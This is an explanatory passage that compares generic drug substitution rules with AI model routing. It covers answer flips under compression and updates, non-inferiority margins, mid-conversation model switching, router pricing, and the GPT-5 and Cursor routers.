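Individual bioequivalence never became the standard. The studies took longer and cost more, and critics doubted that they were needed. Senn (2001), in *Statistical issues in bioequivalance*, argued that the dispute partly reflected confusion about the purpose of bioequivalence trials, and that guidelines for individual bioequivalence might prove unnecessary. The FDA included the method in its 2001 guidance, but its 2022 draft guidance described individual bioequivalence as "not currently used" in regulation. The final version, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), replaced the 2001 guidance in May 2026.

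The theoretical objection remains valid, because an average can hide differences between people that cancel out. But there are few possible causes of such differences when two tablets contain the same amount of the same molecule. The case for trusting the average is therefore much stronger for simple generics than for products that differ in more ways.

### Drugs with little room for error

For some drugs, such as the blood thinner warfarin, a small change in dose or blood level can cause treatment to fail or do serious harm. Regulators call these narrow therapeutic index drugs, and a modest difference that would not matter for most drugs might matter for them.

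The FDA recommends a stricter study for them. Volunteers take each product twice, over four periods, so researchers can compare how consistent each product is as well as how much drug it delivers on average. The FDA also adjusts the acceptance limits to how much blood levels of the brand-name drug vary within the same person, so a generic of a very steady drug has to match it more closely. When the agency proposed its current statistical approach in 2022, it advised that such generics also pass the ordinary 80 to 125 percent test, according to RAPS's *FDA updates statistical approaches*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals.

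Scaling can also loosen the limits. If a person's blood levels vary by 30 percent or more between doses of the same product, a study may need a hundred volunteers or more to meet the fixed limits, and the expense could deter companies from making a generic. For these highly variable drugs, the FDA allows a scaled test that accounts for the variation.

Experts disagree about whether ordinary generics of narrow-index drugs ever caused much harm. Sarpatwari and colleagues describe case reports and observational studies in which patients seemed to fare differently after a switch, and some drug safety experts thought the standard limits were too wide. Better-controlled studies found no link between switching and worse disease, and a council of the American Medical Association concluded that evidence of clinical differences "either does not exist or is extremely weak". The controlled studies deserve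 more weight, because a patient whose condition worsens soon after a switch may well have worsened anyway. Sarpatwari and colleagues favored paying doctors to prescribe ordinary generics, but they still advised against such payments for narrow-index drugs until there was more evidence.

### Biosimilars and the "interchangeable" label

Biological drugs, such as insulin and antibody treatments, come from living cells. Their molecules are large and complex, small changes in manufacturing can alter them, and the immune system sometimes reacts to them. Another company cannot make an exact copy, so regulators look for a close match, called a biosimilar.

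For biosimilars, US law separates approval from pharmacy substitution, which generics get together. A biosimilar must be "highly similar" to the original, with no clinically meaningful differences in safety, purity or potency. To be labelled "interchangeable", it must also be expected to produce the same clinical result "in any given patient". If patients take it more than once, switching back and forth must carry no more risk than staying on the original. A doctor can prescribe any biosimilar by name, but a pharmacist can substitute only an interchangeable one without consulting the prescriber. Substitution is also subject to state law, which may require the pharmacist to tell the prescriber afterwards.

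Companies used to address the switching requirement with a dedicated trial. RAPS's *Interchangeable biosimilars*, on the FDA's 2019 guidance, quotes a biotech analyst who describes the design. All patients start on the original drug. One group stays on it, while the other switches to the biosimilar, back to the original and then to the biosimilar again. Researchers then compare the groups, mainly on drug levels in the blood and markers of the drug's action in the body, which the FDA considers more sensitive measures than whether patients got better. The trial addresses a question close to the one behind individual bioequivalence, which is whether switching products affects a patient in a way that staying on one would not.

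The American College of Rheumatology, whose members prescribe many of these drugs, welcomed the requirement. The College thought the trials would show what patients were likely to experience when insurers changed the drugs they covered, according to the Center for Biosimilars' *FDA Guidance on Biosimilar Interchangeability Hits the Right Points, Stakeholders Say*.

The FDA has since changed its position. In June 2024 it issued draft guidance under which companies would no longer routinely need switching studies, and in October 2025 it announced that it "now generally does not recommend" them. It pointed out that generics do not need such studies, and that the studies can slow development and make the public doubt biosimilars. Biological drugs made up 5 percent of US prescriptions but 51 percent of drug spending in 2024, while biosimilars' market share was still below 20 percent.

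The evidence seems to support the change. In a presentation on biosimilars, the FDA says that the switching risk that worried people when Congress was drafting the law "has not been observed thus far". The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank that wants to abolish the separate label, cites a 2023 FDA meta-analysis that found no increased risk when patients switched. Pooled results cannot prove that no patient reacts badly, which the phrase "any given patient" might seem to require, but a single switching trial could not prove that either.

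The change is only partly official. *FAQ* (Schoenthaler, 2026) reports that the new recommendations were still drafts in late August 2026, although the FDA was already advising companies against routine switching studies. The law firm Jones Day's *FDA Biosimilar Playbook Merging Biosimilarity with Interchangeability* (2025) concludes that if the FDA finalized its drafts as written, companies would in practice need the same evidence for both labels, at least for therapeutic proteins. "Interchangeable" remains a separate legal status because guidance cannot repeal a statute, and manufacturers' groups are asking Congress to change the definition, according to RAPS's *Manufacturers seek more alignment, consistency in FDA biosimilar, interchangable strategy document*.

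### Therapeutic interchange

Sometimes a different drug would also work, and switching to it is called therapeutic interchange. Olmesartan (Benicar) and telmisartan (Micardis), for example, both lower blood pressure by blocking the same hormone. When Sarpatwari and colleagues wrote about this pair, telmisartan was available as a cheap generic and olmesartan was not, so switching could save money for patients who had no particular need for olmesartan.

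The FDA's equivalence ratings do not cover substitution between drugs with different active ingredients. The Orange Book preface gives the example of meperidine and morphine, which the FDA does not compare even though both treat pain. A bioequivalence test could not show whether one can replace the other, because equal blood levels of two different molecules do not imply equal effects. Someone has to judge whether the second drug suits the patient, considering their other illnesses, their other medicines and how they responded to similar drugs before.

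Sarpatwari and colleagues cite a ProPublica estimate that taxpayers would have saved $300 million in 2011 if just 913 physicians had followed common interchange practices. They still opposed paying doctors to make these switches, because a different active ingredient exposes patients to slightly more risk than a generic does.

Ordinary substitution laws do not let pharmacists make therapeutic interchanges on their own. Pharmacists generally need the prescriber's agreement, either for the individual patient or in advance, for example under a hospital policy that lists which drugs may replace which. Without an agreement already in place, a pharmacist who thinks telmisartan would work just as well has to call the doctor for a new prescription.

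## What equivalence would have to mean for AI models

When DeepSeek planned to answer V4 Pro requests with V4.1 Flash, it justified the switch by saying that Flash was better on all key metrics. Such claims usually rely on benchmark scores, which are weaker evidence than they seem. The FDA's five criteria for drug equivalence help show what these scores leave out, although some of the criteria apply to models better than others.

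### The drug criteria applied to models

The FDA compares only products it has already approved as safe and effective. No regulator certifies that a general-purpose model works, so a rating could establish only that the substitute is about as good as the requested model, and both could give poor medical advice.

A model's weights are the closest thing it has to an active ingredient. Two different models therefore fail the FDA's second criterion, no matter how close their scores are, even if the same company made both. Routing between them resembles therapeutic interchange, except that a software prediction replaces the prescriber's agreement.

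The same model weights running on another company's servers come much closer to a generic drug. So does a copy at lower precision, although only testing can show whether the rounding matters. The criterion also covers strength, and reasoning effort is a reasonable counterpart to dose. V4 Pro at low effort is therefore not equivalent to V4 Pro at max, just as a 10 mg tablet is not equivalent to a 40 mg one.

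Labeling is easier to apply to AI models. Schmalbach describes the model card, a short document that covers a model's intended uses, test results and known risks. A host that serves a 4-bit copy under the 16-bit original's card mislabels the copy.

The FDA's manufacturing rules help keep every batch of a drug like the one it assessed. Compressed models also vary from one file to the next, even when the same method compresses the same model. Many compression methods use a sample of text to determine how to round the weights. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applied two popular 4-bit methods to four models, drawing five different samples from the same body of text. Changing only the sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. A rating for "the 4-bit version" of a model would have to specify which 4-bit file it covered.

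Bioequivalence is the hardest criterion to translate because it relies on a single measurement, the level of drug in the blood, to stand in for the drug's effects. One possible counterpart for language models is total variation, which Felicio (2026) studied in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the original model and its copy give each possible next token after the same text. If the original gives "yes" 60 percent and "no" 40 percent, and the copy gives each 50 percent, the total variation is 10 percent. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models, total variation nearly matched the share of places where the copy's most likely next token differed from the original's.

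Measuring total variation requires no answer key, which makes it attractive for checking compressed copies. But Felicio warns that a copy closer to the original isn't always more accurate on tasks. The measure is also of little use for unrelated models that divide text into tokens differently, a problem Sheng and Lu (2026) met in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* when comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3. Similarly, blood levels don't help in comparing drugs whose molecules differ. For most switches between different models, it is more practical to compare their answers.

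### Equal scores, different answers

Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. They could be right on the same 800. At the other extreme, each could be right on all 200 questions that the other gets wrong. Both would then be right on only 600, and a customer who switched models would see 200 answers go from right to wrong and 200 go from wrong to right. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves the general rule that if two models each answer a share *a* of the questions correctly, the share that both get right can be anything from 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) up to *a*.

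Real pairs of models are less extreme, but the effect is large enough to matter. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called these changes "flips". They compressed several open models in six ways and ran seven standard tests on them. Scores changed by at most about 2 points, yet five of the six methods flipped many answers, up to 13.6 percent.

The gains and losses probably cancel because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. Dutta and colleagues found that models are less sure of their wrong answers. When the researchers compressed the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 4 bits, 13.2 percent of its wrong answers on a broad exam changed, compared with 5.0 percent of its right ones. Some of those wrong answers became right. If right and wrong answers changed equally easily, a random disturbance ought to break more answers than it repairs,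 because a multiple-choice question has one right option and several wrong ones.

Singh gathered 1,707 public comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one test. The median change in score was 2.2 points, but the median share of answers that flipped between right and wrong was 12 percent. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, yet some answers flipped in 128 of them. In the worst case, on a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

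Compression now changes fewer answers than it did then. In Singh's data, the median share of flips was 13.7 percent for community-made copies of 2023 models and 4.8 percent for more recent releases from one vendor. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, report that a 4-bit copy of an image-reading model changed only 265 of 9,000 answers. At that level, calling a compressed copy a generic seems fair, at least for the task the researchers tested.

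Updates seem to change more answers than careful compression does. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 exam questions to the old and new versions of two small open models, asking each question ten times to separate real changes from random variation. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the average score rose by 1.6 points, but the model became reliably better on 11.0 percent of questions and reliably worse on 10.3 percent. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the average rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3 percent of questions better and 12.7 percent worse, although chance alone could have produced that many declines. The new Llama did worse in physics, and the new Qwen did worse in law. A law firm that upgraded to Qwen 3 because of its higher average might have ended up with a model less suited to its work.

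Returning to an older model can lose more correct judgments than upgrading to a newer one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, a 2026 study, examines models that judge whether search results are relevant. Upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7 percent of the older model's correct judgments, but returning from 3.1 to 3 lost 21.8 percent of the newer model's. The loss also depended on the prompt. Upgrading from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 lost 4.8 percent of correct judgments with one prompt and 11.5 percent with another.

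A provider could try to predict which answers a switch would make worse and send only those questions to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested this approach with six pairs of old and new models on six benchmarks. Signals such as low confidence helped on some tasks, but none worked best for every task and pair.

How much the flips matter depends on the customer. Someone opening an app for the first time loses little if the served model makes as many mistakes as the requested one, but on different questions. A developer who has checked the requested model's answers on 500 contract clauses loses the benefit of that checking. In the terms Anderson and Hauck used for drugs, equal average scores are evidence of prescribability but not of switchability.

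### A test with a margin

A non-inferiority test can show that a substitute is not worse than the requested model by more than a stated margin. With a margin of 2 points and 1,000 questions, it would run as follows:

1. Declare in advance that a loss of less than 2 points is acceptable.
2. Give both models the same 1,000 questions and mark every answer right or wrong.
3. Subtract the requested model's score from the substitute's.
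4. Find *d*, the share of questions that exactly one of the two models got right.
5. Calculate a 90 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the difference in scores plus or minus 1.645 × √(*d*/1,000).
6. Pass the substitute only if the bottom of the interval is above −2 points.

If the two models have equal scores and differ on 10 percent of the questions, the interval is about ±1.6 points and the substitute passes. If they have equal scores but differ on 30 percent, the interval is about ±2.8 points and the substitute fails, because the data don't rule out a loss of more than 2 points. A substitute that scores 1 point lower fails even if the models differ on only 10 percent of the questions, because its interval runs from about −2.6 to +0.6.

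An equivalence test would also require the top of the interval to be below +2 points, so a clearly better model would fail it. Non-inferiority is the more sensible standard for a customer who only wants to avoid a worse model.

A substitute that is as good as the original can still fail if the test has too few questions. Under the formula Singh uses, the test would need about 1,550 questions to give such a substitute an 80 percent chance of passing if the two models differ on 10 percent of the questions, and about 4,640 if they differ on 30 percent. Giving both models the same questions keeps these numbers down. Singh estimates that treating the two sets of results as unrelated would typically require about four times as many questions.

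However, the test has a serious weakness, because flips count against a substitute only by widening the interval, and adding questions narrows it again. With 5,000 questions, two models with equal scores that differ on 30 percent of them would have an interval of about ±1.3 points, so the substitute would pass despite 1,500 flipped answers.

Customers who need switchability would therefore want a separate limit on flips. A limit of zero would be unfair, because even a single model can give different answers to the same question. A better rule would compare the flips between the two models with the flips between two runs of the requested model. For much the same reason, the FDA has volunteers take each product twice in studies of narrow therapeutic index drugs.

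### Who sets the margin, and for which tasks

A two-point margin is a choice, and researchers choose very different margins. The analysis published with *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, tests whether models do equally well in both languages. It allows a gap of 10 points, so all 12 models passed, including four with detectable gaps of up to 4.8 points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares eight models using a margin of 5 points and also gives results at 3 and 7.

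Companies that release compressed models often set no margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, drawn from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, and none had declared a margin in advance. The results of Singh's own audit depended on the margin used. An early version used the largest score difference that each source reported as that source's margin, and found that four claims relied on too small a test. Singh later withdrew that approach as a mistake. With a uniform margin of 2 points, only one of the 11 claims with enough data fell short.

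The FDA's limits of 80 and 125 percent also rest on judgment, but the FDA does not sell drugs. A provider that saves money on every substitution has a reason to prefer a wide margin. A strict margin also costs more to test because it requires more questions. On MMLU, a common multiple-choice exam, Singh estimates that a test typically needs 2,164 questions for a 2-point margin and 8,656 for a 1-point margin.

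A developer can set a margin for its own product, but someone using a chat app can't negotiate one. A provider that claims equivalence should at least state the margin before the test and publish the individual answers afterwards, as Singh proposes. Anyone who thinks the margin is too generous could then apply a stricter one.

The same margin also allows a larger relative increase in errors when the requested model is more accurate. A loss of 2 percentage points raises the error rate from 20 to 22 percent if the requested model is right 80 percent of the time, but doubles it from 2 to 4 percent if the model is right 98 percent of the time. For a tool that checks drug doses, a limit on the relative increase in errors would make more sense than a limit in percentage points.

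Ratings would also have to apply to particular tasks. Cacioli's results for physics and law show how a good overall average can hide a decline in one subject, and a developer whose product covers only that subject does not benefit from gains elsewhere.

Right-or-wrong questions also leave out much of what users notice. Rababah and colleagues include consistent style and safety behavior in what accuracy fails to capture. Refusals are fairly easy to add to the test, because a tester can count how many harmful requests each model refuses and how many harmless ones it answers. The two counts need separate margins, because otherwise a model could make up for helping with more harmful requests by refusing fewer harmless ones.

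Safety behavior should count in any general rating of equivalence, because few customers can test it themselves and a rare failure may do serious harm. It is harder to decide whether tone should count, because its importance depends on the use. The FDA lets equivalent tablets differ in color and flavor, and tone matters about as little in a tool that extracts dates from contracts. But tone may be most of what people want from an app they use for company.

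Open-ended writing can also get worse when exam scores do not. Dutta and colleagues gave compressed models 80 two-part writing and reasoning exercises, judged by GPT-4, and found that models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals.

### What routers achieve

Routers exist because a cheaper model is often good enough. *RouterBench* (2024), an early comparison of 11 models on eight sets of tasks, found that costs could vary two- to fivefold for comparable performance. RouteLLM, from the same year, was an early attempt to exploit such gaps. Its developers trained routers to choose between a stronger and a weaker model, using preference data (records of which of two answers a judge liked better). According to Schmalbach, this cut costs while preserving response quality.

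More recent results are mixed. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on 13 leading models and ten datasets, using the best single model, GPT-5, as the baseline. At best, routing raised accuracy by 4 percent, or cut costs by 31.7 percent at the same accuracy. Several routers failed to match GPT-5. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7 percent less accurate, though it chose from its own pool of models, which the researchers could not change.

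Routers do worst on questions that few models can answer. In a separate test with 20 small models, Li and colleagues found 410 questions that no more than three of the models got right. Two of the leading routers picked a model that answered correctly for only about a quarter of these questions. The choice of model matters most for such questions, but a router can easily do badly on them and still have a good average score.

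Averages also make routers that switch only some requests look better than they are. Suppose a router sends 10 percent of requests to a cheaper model that scores 15 points lower on them. The overall score falls by 1.5 points, which is within a 2-point margin, but the customers whose requests were switched get much worse service. A fair test would use only the requests that the router would switch.

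### Switching models mid-conversation

Most benchmarks start each model with a blank page. In practice, a substitute often takes over a conversation that another model began.

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations in which one model wrote every reply except the last and another model wrote the last. It covered all 72 ordered pairings of nine models, with 200 conversations on each of two benchmarks, and compared each result with the second model's result when it wrote every reply. One benchmark, Multi-IF, adds instructions about format, length or wording at each turn and checks whether the final reply obeys them all. On Multi-IF, the effect of a switch ranged from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of 13.

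The largest gain came when the small GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because it followed the pattern the stronger model had set. One of the largest losses came when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5-nano. On Multi-IF, 18 of the 72 switches had a statistically significant effect, compared with about four expected by chance.

The pattern is clearer on longer tasks. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents 58,000 times on 500 real programming tasks. These agents work through a software problem in many steps. The researchers switched between a weaker and a stronger model from the same company partway through, and measured success only on tasks where a switch occurred.

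| Switch | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | With the switch | Share of the gap gained or kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 47% |
| Up, from GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% | 36% |
| Down, from Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 75.8% | 65.6% | 50% |
| Down, from GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 63.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% | 79% |

Switching from the weaker model to the stronger one partway through a task recovered less than half of the difference in quality between them. With the Claude models, it also cost more, at $1.61 per task compared with $0.72 for using Opus from the start. The weaker model's earlier work seems to have hindered the stronger model. When Ganz and colleagues kept the weaker model's code but deleted the record of how it produced that code, the share recovered rose to 64 percent for Claude and 84 percent for GPT.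 Deleting the stronger model's record before switching to the weaker model had the opposite effect.

These results suggest that if a service switches to a small model during an outage and then returns to the requested one, the customer may not get back the quality they ordered. However, Ganz and colleagues tested only one switch per task. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a model that takes over a conversation picks up the earlier model's style, so testing tone on fresh conversations may also mislead.

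The FDA stopped generally recommending switching studies for biosimilars partly because the risk it worried about did not appear. Switching between AI models, however, has had effects in both directions, so a fallback model's rating should include tests in which it takes over partway through.

### User satisfaction as a rival standard

A provider could reply that its users want help rather than exam answers, so a substitute is good enough if they are happy with it. RouteLLM's use of preference data reflects a similar idea. The argument is strongest for requests without a right answer, such as a wedding toast, because users are good judges of what they like. This standard also lets customers decide, rather than whoever wrote the benchmark. If people compare two models' replies side by side and have no preference, it is hard to see what they lose from a switch.

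People often ask a model a question because they do not know the answer. A subscriber who asks about a lease may be as pleased with a confident mistake as with correct advice, and may discover the mistake only when the landlord objects. Similarly, high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so a patient whose tablet is too weak may feel well.

Satisfaction is also hard to measure fairly. A user who rates the served model's answer highly has not seen what the requested model would have written. Blind side-by-side comparisons solve that problem, but their averages, like accuracy scores, can hide differences. An even split could mean that nobody cares which model answers, or that half the users strongly prefer one model and half strongly prefer the other.

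User satisfaction is a good standard of equivalence for tone and open-ended writing, but a poor one for facts, code or safety. A provider that relies on it should at least use blind comparisons and report results separately for users who requested a model by name, since they are most likely to notice a difference.

### Can a rating last?

Models change much faster than drugs. DeepSeek put eleven versions behind "deepseek-chat" in about two years, so a rating that took a year to produce would often describe a model that no longer existed.

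Testing models is quicker and cheaper than testing drugs, which requires recruiting volunteers and taking their blood. Li and colleagues spent $2,772 to collect and grade about 161,500 answers from leading models, or less than two cents each. At that rate, putting 5,000 questions to both a requested model and its substitute would cost about $170, so a provider could afford to repeat the test with every new version.

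An equivalence rating would need to name two pinned model versions and lapse when either one changed, much as a generic drug can lose its rating after a change to the brand-name drug. An alias could have a rating only for the version it pointed to at the time. Once it pointed to a different version, it would be unrated until someone repeated the test.

The objection is stronger when applied to the test questions. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in training data, and better models eventually answer nearly all of them correctly. Writing thousands of new questions for each important task costs far more than running them. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of models. Nine models make 72 ordered pairs, and each pair might need separate tests for law, coding, refusals and taking over mid-conversation.

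Ratings are therefore most practical for switches that a provider makes repeatedly and can plan, such as a fixed fallback or the replacement for a retired model. Rating every pair is harder when a router chooses among a dozen models for each request, but the provider could compare the substitute's answers with the requested model's on a sample of switched requests. Without a rating or such a comparison, the provider has no good basis for telling customers that the substitute is equivalent.

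## Routing to save money and who keeps the savings

Some states have rules about who saves money when a pharmacist replaces a brand-name drug with a generic. California's *Business and Professions Code section 4073* allows the switch only if the generic costs the patient less than the prescribed drug, counting any professional fee. Florida Statutes' *Substitution of drugs* (2024) requires the pharmacist to pass on "the full amount of the savings" to the customer.

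These rules address a conflict of interest, since the pharmacist both chooses and sells the product. Suppose a pharmacy buys a brand-name drug for $40, sells it for $50, and can get the generic for $10. If it sold the generic for $50 too, its margin would rise from $10 to $40 and the patient would save nothing. California would let it charge $49. If Florida's "savings" means the difference in what the pharmacy pays, the price there would have to fall to $20, leaving the pharmacy the same $10 margin it makes on the brand.

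Pharmacists in California may choose whether to substitute a cheaper drug, so they need an incentive to do it. Florida requires substitution, so it can remove that incentive by denying pharmacists a share of the savings. Routing is optional, like substitution in California, so a provider might route less if a rule took away everything it gained from routing.

Pharmacists in California must also tell the customer about the cheaper drug and name it on the label, unless the prescriber orders otherwise. In Florida, they must tell the customer the price difference and explain that the customer may refuse the cheaper drug.

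### Per-token prices and flat subscriptions

Developers usually pay for AI models by the token, while most individuals who pay buy a monthly subscription. Routing a request to a cheaper model can therefore lower a developer's bill, but when a subscriber's request is routed this way, the fee stays the same and the provider can keep the savings.

Take a request with 10,000 tokens of input, such as a long contract, and a 2,000-token answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* prices the company's most capable generally available model for technical work at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the smaller Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10. The request therefore costs 16 cents on Fable and 4 cents on Sonnet. If a customer asks for Fable and a router serves Sonnet, the result depends on how the seller charges:

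| The seller charges | Customer pays for this request | Who keeps the saving |
|---|---|---|
| The served model's rate | 4 cents | Customer |
| The served model's rate, less 10 percent | 3.6 cents | Customer |
| The requested model's rate | 16 cents | Seller |
| A flat monthly fee | Nothing extra | Seller |

GitHub actually offers the 10 percent discount. Paid subscribers who let its coding assistant choose the model pay 10 percent less than that model's rate, according to the company's *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task* (2026). California's rule would permit the first two arrangements in the table and forbid the other two.

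The 12-cent gap is a difference in price, and outsiders don't know how much the provider's costs differ. A provider that bills at the served model's rate takes in less money when it serves Sonnet instead of Fable, so it gains only if Sonnet is more profitable or Fable's capacity is scarce. With a flat fee, the provider keeps all the money it saves on computing, so the incentive to use a cheaper model can be large. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI charged developers $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra and 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna.

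However, switching to a model with a lower rate can raise the bill. Through caching, providers store the text a model has already processed in a conversation and charge much less to reuse it. Suppose a conversation on Fable 5.2 has reached 100,000 tokens and the next answer takes 2,000. At Fable's cached rate of 20 cents per million tokens, the history costs 2 cents and the answer costs 8, for a total of 10 cents. Sonnet has lower rates but no stored copy, so the customer pays full price for the history and the same turn costs 22 cents. A router that compared only the listed rates would choose Sonnet and more than double the customer's bill for that turn. GitHub says its router switches at points that avoid unnecessary costs of this kind.

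Routing can also cost more than using the larger model throughout if the smaller model fails and the larger one has to finish the job. This happened with the Claude models that Ganz and colleagues tested. A fair test for routing would count the whole cost of completing the task, just as California's rule counts the pharmacist's fee as part of the price.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that sent each ChatGPT message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The router replaced a menu of models that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called a "very confusing mess".

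Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that after GPT-5 launched, people missed older models they had used as therapists, friends and romantic partners, and developers complained of worse performance. Many users had thought GPT-5 was a single model, and some suspected OpenAI of trying to fool them. Faulty routing caused some of the problems, and OpenAI said it had fixed the fault. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routers, suspected that the system sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and combined answers that contradicted each other, but he could not confirm this.

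OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, the main earlier model, for paying users and raised usage limits. According to *OpenAI Partially Rolls Back GPT-5, Restores GPT-4o for Subscribers*, on the news aggregator Particle.news, the new limit was up to 3,000 reasoning requests a week, and OpenAI had begun changing the interface to show which model answered.

Shortly after the launch, Altman said that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. These figures suggest that OpenAI did not build the router to give people weaker models. Reasoning models cost more to run, so the router was giving many people a more expensive product than they would have picked, at no extra charge. The higher limits may explain some of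 the increase among Plus subscribers, and the figures don't cover how often the router sent someone to a weaker model than they would have chosen.

Read literally, California's rule would forbid even this free upgrade, because it requires the substitute to cost the patient less, and ChatGPT's price stayed the same. The rule works for products with separate prices and can't be applied unchanged to subscriptions.

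In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, to a reasoning model. OpenAI described the change as "removing automatic model switching for reasoning" in a release note quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs*. These users would now get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected Thinking themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

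OpenAI wrote that it was making the change "to maximize choice", and it told WIRED magazine that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. But according to The Decoder, WIRED's source said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Gizmodo interpreted the change as a way to cut costs. These explanations are compatible, but "choice" is the least convincing because fewer than 1 percent of free users had been using reasoning models before the router arrived, so OpenAI could expect most of them to stay on the cheap default.

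Free users had asked for ChatGPT and still got it after the rollback, so the rollback was not a substitution. But changing the default for hundreds of millions of people could save more money than many individual switches. A disclosure rule that covered only switches from a requested model would not apply to this kind of change. OpenAI announced the rollback, though probably few free users read release notes.

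OpenAI later gave paying customers more control. Its *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes a setting that turns automatic switching between the Instant and Thinking models on or off.

### Cursor's router

In July 2026 the coding tool Cursor launched a router for business customers, with modes called Intelligence, Balance and Cost. Cursor said that Intelligence came close to Anthropic's Fable model in user satisfaction at about 60 percent lower cost. It also said that three large customers who tried the router early had saved 30 to 50 percent with no loss of quality.

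The size of the saving depends on what the customer would have used otherwise. Cursor calculated the 30 to 50 percent saving by comparison with the price of sending every request to Claude Opus 4.8. This baseline is plausible, since about 60 percent of Cursor's users rely on one model for most of their work. But a team that already gave its simple jobs to a cheap model would save less.

Cursor also published the cost per commit (a saved set of changes to the code), which was $12.69 for Fable 5, $7.34 for Opus 4.8, $6.76 for Intelligence mode and $4.63 for Balance mode. Per commit, Intelligence was 47 percent cheaper than Fable but only 8 percent cheaper than Opus. Balance was 37 percent cheaper than Opus. Other sellers claim smaller savings. The newsletter *The Pulse*, from The Pragmatic Engineer, lists savings of 20 to 25 percent for Factory's router and around 30 percent for Not Diamond's.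 These savings are believable, since the best router that Li and colleagues tested saved about as much.

Who gets the savings depends on the mode. According to Cursor, the Balance and Intelligence modes bill at the rate of the model that answers, while Cost mode charges a fixed rate per token whichever model answers. Balance and Intelligence are about twice as expensive as Cost mode on average. This surprised at least one customer, who replied to Cursor's forum announcement that "Auto" had always meant a cheap flat rate. The customer's Auto setting had apparently switched to Balance and started billing at the rates of expensive models, without a banner or an email. The customer acknowledged that their own setup might be the cause. If it was not, the customer was paying more for a setting with the same name, even though Cursor had billed each request at the correct rate.

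By default, Cursor hides which model served a request in Balance and Intelligence, so that people judge the results "on their own merit rather than by model name". A team's administrator can choose to show it. The model's name can also appear on the bill, as in a charge labeled with GPT-5.6 Sol that the same forum post describes. The person paying may therefore learn which model answered even if the programmer does not.

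A router can also favor the seller's own products. By November 2026, Cursor's *Available models* listed the Grok models among Cursor's own, and the router would not run for a company that blocked Grok 4.6. In a bug report titled *Auto router broken, ONLY ever picks Grok 4.5*, one user complained that every request went to Grok and pointed out that Grok's maker was buying Cursor.

One bug report is weak evidence of favoritism, and Cursor has a reasonable explanation, which is that the router needs a model that is both strong and cheap. Customers may also benefit. In Balance and Intelligence modes, Cursor adds a fee to most requests that go to other companies' models, so a Grok answer avoids it. In Cost mode, according to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor Auto Mode in 2026-Aug* (2026), Grok 4.5 often answers, at a flat rate that is usually cheaper than choosing Grok directly. The same reply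 called a complaint about the mode's lack of transparency a "fair point". Customers can't distinguish favoritism from good routing unless they can see which model answered. A rule like Florida's would not help, because a company can pass on the entire saving and still gain by steering customers to its own product.

### Paying for a blocked request

Anthropic's Fable models run safety checks on every request and may pass a flagged one to an Opus model. The customer can then end up paying for two models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* sets out the rules for developers:

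- If the check blocks a request before the model writes anything, Anthropic charges for the input only when the request falls under biology, the development of competing AI models, or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. A block in another category, such as cybersecurity, is free.
- If the check interrupts an answer, the customer pays for the input and for whatever the model had already written.
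- The fallback model's answer is a separate charge, at that model's own rate. A credit covers the cost of caching the conversation a second time.

Suppose a developer sends Fable 5.1 a biology question with 10,000 tokens of input, and the check blocks it immediately. At $10 per million input tokens, the blocked attempt costs 10 cents. Opus 5, which costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, then writes a 2,000-token answer for another 10 cents. Ignoring caching, the developer pays 20 cents for the smaller model's answer, the same as an answer from Fable 5.1 would have cost. California's rule would not allow this charge. If the question had been classified as cybersecurity, the blocked attempt would have been free.

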